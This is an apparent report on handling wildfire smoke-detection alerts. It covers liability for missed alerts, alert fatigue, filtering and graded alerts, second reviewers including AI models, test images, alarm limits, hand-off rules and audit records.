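A Texas House of Representatives committee that investigated the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde treated missed lockdown alerts as a failure of the institution as well as of individuals. A person, not a detector, had sent the alert through a phone-based system. The committee found that some teachers never got it, partly because of poor wireless coverage. The district had also sent dozens of alerts in the preceding months, mostly about police chases near the school, and the committee found that these had made staff respond to all alerts with less urgency.

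Courts have ruled more often on emergency calls than on detectors, and those rulings offer little help to the victim of an unopened alert. In New York, a person who sues over a failure to protect them usually has to show that they were in direct contact with the authorities and relied on a promise of help. Amalia DeLong's family could show this because she had called 911 about an intruder and the operator had told her that help was coming. The operator recorded the wrong address, and she was stabbed to death. In 1983 the state's highest court upheld damages against the city and county that ran the service.

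English courts have treated fire and ambulance services differently. In 1997 the Court of Appeal held that a fire brigade has no general duty in negligence to answer a call for help, though it can be liable if it makes the danger worse. In 2000 the court held an ambulance service liable for arriving much too late after accepting a call.

The owner of a house below a camera hasn't called for help or been promised any, and probably doesn't know that the alert exists. Under the New York test, they would struggle to show either contact or reliance. In England, a fire service that never opened the alert would be in a similar position to the brigade that never came. New South Wales's rural fire law also protects people who act under it in good faith. The vendor could point out that it delivered the alert, and its contract may limit its liability anyway. The crew isn't accountable because nobody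 told it about the alert.

An employer, a coroner or a public inquiry can still hold people accountable without legal liability. It is fairest to start with the agency, because it chose the recipients, the staffing and what happens if nobody acknowledges an alert. The officer should also be held accountable if the agency had clearly assigned the task, the alert arrived in time and the officer was free to read it. Establishing those facts requires a log of when each alert reached a phone and when somebody opened it. If the log shows only when the vendor sent the alert, investigators can't tell whether the officer ignored it or had no phone signal.

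## Tested ways to keep alerts within what staff can handle

A service can send its staff fewer alerts, make each alert easier to judge, or change how people review them. Any of these can also hide a real emergency, so the cost in missed fires matters as much as the time saved. None of the evidence below comes from a controlled trial in a fire, police or ambulance service:

| Measure | Where the evidence comes from |
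|---|---|
| Confirmation by a second camera, filters for permitted burns | Operators' experience |
| Merging repeated alerts, a second software check | Operators' experience and recorded images |
| Graded alerts, dedicated reviewers, breaks | Laboratory experiments |
| A second reviewer | Laboratory experiments, with mixed results |
| Test images | Laboratory experiments and airport practice |
| Limits on alarm rates | Industrial guidance |
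| Alarm settings adapted to the case | A small hospital study |
| Rules for handing over an alert | Incidents and inquiries |

### Fewer alerts

The volunteers behind the 2019 Californian prototype later ran a public detector on about 100 cameras. Govil (2021), in *Lessons learned from operating a public wildfire detection system*, reports that users were less tolerant of false alarms than they claimed. A service that sets its threshold by asking staff how many alerts they can tolerate may therefore set it too low.

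The volunteers responded by adding more filters. One ignored the part of the image well above the horizon, where clouds set off many false alarms. Another took any square the software scored as smoke, scored four overlapping squares around it, and dropped the alert if none of them scored above 0.5. False alerts fell to 20 a day, or 0.2 per camera, compared with 0.66 per camera in the 2019 test. Some of the improvement may be due to the weather, since the earlier test covered only nine days in autumn. Govil doesn't say how many real fires the filters screened out.

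The same system looks for confirmation from a second camera and marks on a map where the two lines of sight cross. Govil says a second view makes people more confident that a fire is real, but he didn't measure the effect, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test.

The system could miss many fires if a second camera had to confirm every alert. Suppose the second camera can see only half of the fires in the invented district, and its software flags 90% of those. Sensitivity would then fall from 0.9 to about 0.4. It would be safer to move an alert up the queue when two cameras agree and still have a person check the rest.

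A stricter detector can also confirm alerts from a more sensitive one. Nagaraja, Zhao and Bartos, in *Scalable Automated Video Labeling for Early Wildfire Smoke Detection*, ran two detectors on 144 image sequences, each covering about 40 minutes before and after a fire started. The sensitive detector correctly found smoke in 111 sequences, gave false alarms in 10 and found nothing in 23. The strict one found smoke in 110, gave false alarms in 4 and found nothing in 30. The strict detector took an average of 10.8 minutes to find a fire, compared with 7.0 for the sensitive one, so waiting for it to confirm an alert would add a delay of nearly four minutes on a typical fire. The researchers scored the detectors separately, so a system that required both to agree could miss more fires than either did alone.

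They also found that the sensitive detector gave more false alarms under heavy cloud, and they suggest extra confirmation in those conditions. Limiting it to cloudy days would avoid the delay on clear ones. SmokeD's vendor page *Our Projects* credits a double check with significantly fewer false alarms in Austin, Texas, but gives no figures.

A filter for permitted burns would compare each alert's location with the day's permits. Sonoma County took a cruder approach in 2021 and paused its system until the burning season ended. This stopped the nuisance alerts, but also any alerts about real wildfires. A filter would block fewer alerts, but it could still hide a permitted burn that had escaped. It could also hide a wildfire several kilometres behind a permitted burn, because both would be in the same direction from a single camera. Lowering the alert's priority and showing the permit beside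 it seems better than deleting the alert, as long as it returns to full priority if the smoke spreads beyond the permitted area.

Merging repeat alerts is less risky, but a reviewer who dismisses the first alert may still need to see a later one. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) reports that when its detector missed smoke at first, it usually detected the smoke once the plume had grown. A reviewer may likewise recognise smoke after ten minutes that looked like haze after two. If the software files every later alert under the first dismissal, the reviewer won't see the larger plume. The software could instead reopen the alert when the smoke has grown by a set amount, which a service could choose by replaying images of old fires.

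### Better alerts

Most detectors present every alert above the threshold in the same way. A graded display shows which alerts are more likely to be real. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this on 44 students in the simulated chemical plant. Each student saw 68 alerts in 100 containers and couldn't check any of them. The only difference was how many grades the alerts had:

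| Display | Alert | Share that were real | Number of alerts | Number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer needless repairs than the others but missed about as many faults. With three grades, students ignored nearly all of the 34 yellow alerts, though about six were real. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may have treated yellow as an all-clear, in which case a higher threshold would have had the same effect. This is a serious problem for smoke detection, because a new fire's faint plume may well get the lowest grade. A fire service that used grades would need a rule that someone opens even the lowest-grade alerts within a set time.

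In a related experiment, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that students did best when alerts were graded and they could check the raw data. Checking slowed them down at their other task when all the alerts looked the same, but not when the alerts were graded.

Graded alerts don't make up for a threshold that is too low. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks, and that graded alerts did not reduce the harm.

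Recent images are probably the most useful raw data for reviewing smoke alerts. Govil's team joined the last few minutes of images into a time-lapse and found it very helpful for telling smoke from other things, though they didn't test it formally. Users asked for notifications, so they wouldn't have to watch the website, and for a way to limit alerts to their own area. An alert could also show what earlier alerts from the same spot turned out to be. This would help reviewers recognize fog that appears at the same time every morning, but it might encourage them to dismiss a real fire that started there at that hour.

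### Dedicated reviewers and breaks

The flight simulator experiments suggest that people check better when they have nothing else to do. But staffing one seat around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, and the invented district's alerts take only 40 minutes a day to check. Twenty such districts could share one seat, and the reviewer on duty would be busy a little over half the time. Alerts would wait about two and a half minutes on average, according to the earlier queue formula. The reviewers would also see three or four real fires a day between them instead of one every five or six days, although real fires would still make up less than 1% of the alerts.

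Districts that share a reviewer face the same problems as those that use a vendor's analyst centre. The reviewer knows less about each area, and a windy afternoon can bring a rush of alerts from every district at once.

Regular breaks are easier to arrange if at least two people are on shift. A half-hour break restored performance on Mackworth's Clock Test, but participants in that test watched continuously. A reviewer who opens 20 alerts a day already has plenty of breaks, so rotating reviewers would matter more in a busy centre. The person leaving should hand over any open alerts by name, since an unfinished check is easy to lose at a shift change.

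### A second reviewer

The invented district could add a second reviewer who, like the first, passes 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones. It would then have to choose whether to send an alert to the officers if either reviewer passes it, or only if both do.

If either reviewer can pass an alert on, a real alert is lost only when both dismiss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. False alerts also get through unless both reviewers dismiss them, so the officers receive 20 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 2, false alerts a day. If both reviewers must pass an alert on, sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73, and false alerts fall to 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 a day.

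| In the invented district, per year | Overall sensitivity | Real fires passed on | False alerts passed on | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.81 | 59 | 365 | 14% |
| Either of two may pass | 0.89 | 65 | 712 | 8% |
| Both must agree | 0.73 | 53 | 18 | 74% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree misses more fires than letting either one pass an alert, but it takes less staff time. If both must agree, the second reviewer checks only the alerts that the first has passed, about one a day. If either may pass an alert, the second reviewer has to check the 19 a day that the first has dismissed. Many services already require two people to agree, without having chosen to. For example, when a vendor's analyst screens alerts for a duty officer, who then decides whether the smoke is real, an alert goes ahead only if both pass it.

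These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same image probably don't, because a plume too faint for one will often be too faint for the other.

Suppose that 80% of real alerts show obvious smoke, which every reviewer passes, and the other 20% show faint smoke, which each reviewer passes half the time. Each reviewer still passes 90% overall, but both now dismiss the same 5% of real alerts, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Sensitivity under the "either" rule is therefore 0.86 instead of 0.89. Suppose also that a tenth of false alerts look convincing and each reviewer passes half of those. If both must agree, the officers get 0.5 false alerts a day, ten times as many as they would if the reviewers' errors were independent.

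It is still unclear from experiments how much a second reviewer helps with rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that double reading reduced the misses caused by rarity in some studies but not in others. A service could make the two reviewers less likely to make the same errors by giving the second one different evidence, such as another camera's view or an image from three minutes later. It should also hide the first reviewer's verdict, because the second may look less carefully after learning that a colleague dismissed the alert.

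### Test images in the queue

Becker and colleagues note that several other remedies for missing rare targets had not worked in experiments. These include making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Adding known targets to the work has been more successful.

In the researchers' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added either 50 displays that all had a T or a mixed set in which half did, and showed the correct answer after each added display. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms.

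But the added displays helped only with targets like the ones they contained. When students looked for both Ts and Os but every added display had the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, added displays raised detection from 68% to 76%, mainly by drawing students' eyes towards shapes like the ones they had been shown. Becker and colleagues concluded that people improved because targets seemed more common, rather than because of the feedback.

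*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that airports use to insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags. Screeners see threats more often and find out how well they did, and the airport can measure their performance.

To help reviewers of smoke alerts, a service could mix in images of old fires from its own cameras. Adding two a day in the invented district would raise the share of alerts with smoke from 0.9% to about 10%, and take the reviewer around four minutes a day. The added images would also show how often the reviewer dismisses real smoke. After a year, the district could estimate a 10% miss rate to within about 2 percentage points, compared with about 7 using only the real fires.

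Most of the test images should show small, faint plumes, or reviewers may learn to look for large ones. Some should show clouds and dust, to catch reviewers who confirm every alert. The software must also keep test images from triggering a dispatch, because a crew sent to a fire from 2023 would be unavailable for a current one.

### An AI model as the second check

The October 2026 benchmark *AI4Fire* suggests that services would miss too many fires if they let general-purpose AI models dismiss the obvious false alarms, even though these models can check an alert in seconds and don't get tired. The six main models had detection rates of 51–64%, which rose only to 55–74% when they were also given an earlier, smoke-free frame from the same camera for comparison. The highest false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 6%.

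The earlier frame may help less than those figures suggest. In the original test, the time gap between the two frames was longer when the second contained smoke, which could have revealed the answer. When the researchers matched the gaps and hid the clock in the corner of the image, the earlier frame raised average detection from 58% to 65%.

The models did worst in the first ten minutes of a plume, when an alert would have been most valuable. They found 25% to 50% of the smoke in this period when given a single frame, and 36% to 57% when also given an earlier one. *SmokeBench* (Qi, Li and Barnes, 2025) had reported a similar weakness in older models. GPT-4o recognised 93% of the largest plumes but 53% of the smallest, and plume size mattered much more than contrast with the background.

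GPT-6 Astra, the best model at detecting smoke, found 74% of it when given an earlier frame and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clear frames. The hypothetical human reviewer passes on a similar share of false alerts, 5%, but 90% of real ones. If the district let software delete every alert a model labeled clear, it would lose the alerts for 17 to 29 of the 66 fires its detector finds each year, depending on the model.

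Those losses may be overestimated, because AI4Fire's smoke frames include some that a detector would not have flagged, and the flagged ones may be easier to recognise. The benefit may also be overestimated, because the clear frames were ordinary views taken before a fire, whereas a second check would mostly be used on images that a detector had already mistaken for smoke. The researchers also gave the models no examples and did not adjust their reasoning settings, so a model set up or trained for the job might do better.

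Checking again later would catch some of the missed fires. With an earlier frame for comparison, the models recognised smoke in at least one of four frames in 21 to 26 of the 28 fire sequences. But the last of the four frames came 40 minutes after the smoke appeared, so some fires would have burned for a long time before the models detected them.

It would be safer to use a model to sort the queue, so that the reviewer opens the likely alerts first but still looks at the rest. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, an alert it labeled smoke would have about a 12% chance of being real, and an alert it labeled clear would have about a 0.25% chance. If dust set off ten cameras just before a real fire set off an eleventh, the alert for the fire would probably move close to the front.

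### Limits on the number of alerts

Refineries and chemical plants have had targets for alarm rates since 1999, when an association of equipment users published the guide EEMUA 191. According to the control-system maker ABB, the guide recommends an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting EEMUA 191's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude.

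The alarm limits for plant operators would be too high for dispatchers. One alert every ten minutes is 144 a day, and 18 a day overwhelmed Sonoma's dispatchers. Plant operators' alarms concern their main job, running the plant, but dispatchers have to leave other emergencies to look at smoke.

For the earlier example of a dispatcher who spends half the time on calls, the average time from an alert's arrival to a decision would be 13 minutes at the industrial limit of six alerts an hour. Calls would keep the average at 8 minutes even if alerts were so rare that they never had to wait for one another. Limiting alerts can't remove the delay caused by calls, so that would require giving the alerts to someone else. A fire service should therefore set its limit by how long alerts wait in a busy hour, rather than by how many arrive in a day.

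An emergency service also has to decide what happens when alerts reach the limit. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms, each set to sound before 10% of treatments. Together, the alarms sounded before 36% of treatments. Capping the total at 10% by giving each symptom an equal share meant that more of the alarms were right, but they caught fewer of the patients who got worse. Using one risk threshold for all nine symptoms instead produced no alarms for anxiety or nausea. Similarly, a single threshold for every smoke camera could stop alerts from cameras in a hazy valley. On a windy day, sending the extra alerts to a neighbouring control room would be safer than raising the threshold.

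Hospitals have tried adjusting alarm settings to each patient. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with the default settings and 15 with settings adapted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. This supports setting thresholds separately for each camera, but the study was small, and a higher response rate doesn't show whether the adapted settings silenced any important alarms.

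### Handing over an alert

Notifying field staff by text, app and voice call, as *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) describes, spreads the news quickly but doesn't establish who has to act. A sound hand-off needs four rules:

1. One named person decides on the response. Other people may see the alert, but it should be clearly marked as undecided.
2. That person acknowledges the alert by choosing an action, such as sending a crew, watching the smoke or dismissing it with a reason.
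3. If nobody acknowledges it within a set time, the system calls the next person, and finally a staffed control room.
4. A cancellation goes to everyone who got the alert, by the same route, and replaces the picture they received. The system repeats it until each person confirms.

The second rule requires an action because a tap on "received" proves very little. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite earlier work which found that when alarms kept switching on and off, plant operators tended to acknowledge them before working out where they came from.

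Escalation can make an unanswered alert very unlikely. If each of three people answers within two minutes nine times out of ten, and they miss alerts independently of each other, only one alert in 1,000 is still unanswered after six minutes. But the misses may well be related, because all three people could be at the same fire or out of mobile coverage. A staffed control room is therefore a better last step than a fourth person on call.

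The fourth rule would have helped at Kenwood, where the principal noticed the cancellation too late. The case for all four rules rests on incidents like that one, and the rules have drawbacks. Each step of escalation takes up to two more minutes and wakes someone else. Keeping crews uninformed until one person decides would also lose the head start that open radio gave them near Tumut. Crews should probably hear smoke alerts at once so they can start getting ready. Police should hear about a suspected gun only after the decision, because a mistaken response can be dangerous.

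### Records that reveal fatigue and complacency

Alert fatigue and automation complacency can both lead to a missed fire, but they leave different traces:

| What the records show | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Staff open alerts later, or not at all, after weeks with many false ones | Alert fatigue |
| Staff confirm alerts within seconds, without playing the time-lapse, and pass test images of clouds | Automation bias |
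| Staff look at the live cameras less often, and callers report visible fires that the software missed | Automation complacency |

None of these is proof, since a reviewer may confirm alerts quickly because the smoke is obvious, but a change over several months would be a reason to investigate. Besides the totals needed to judge a detector, the service should keep the following for each alert:

- the image, the score, the threshold and the software version
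- when the alert reached each person, when they opened it and when they decided
- who decided, what they chose and why
- whether they played the time-lapse or looked at another camera
- how many calls and other alerts were open at the time, and how long the person had been on shift
- when each recipient opened a cancellation
- what the crew found, or what later reports showed.

The service also has to audit dismissed alerts, but it won't learn much from a small random sample. The reviewer in the invented example dismisses about 6,900 false alerts a year and 7 real ones, so an auditor who checked 100 at random would most likely find no real fires. The auditor can find missed fires much more efficiently by starting from the list of known fires and looking for dismissed alerts nearby, as FireWatch did after the Australian trial. The auditor can then check the dismissed alerts with the highest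 scores, which may include fires that went out before anyone reported them.

Reviewers should know that the audit is mainly meant to improve the system. If they expect to be punished for every real fire they dismiss, they can protect themselves by passing every alert, and the officers will be back to 20 false alerts a day. Because it is easy to agree with a decision someone has already made, the audit would be fairer if it mixed passed and dismissed alerts and hid the reviewer's decisions from the auditor.
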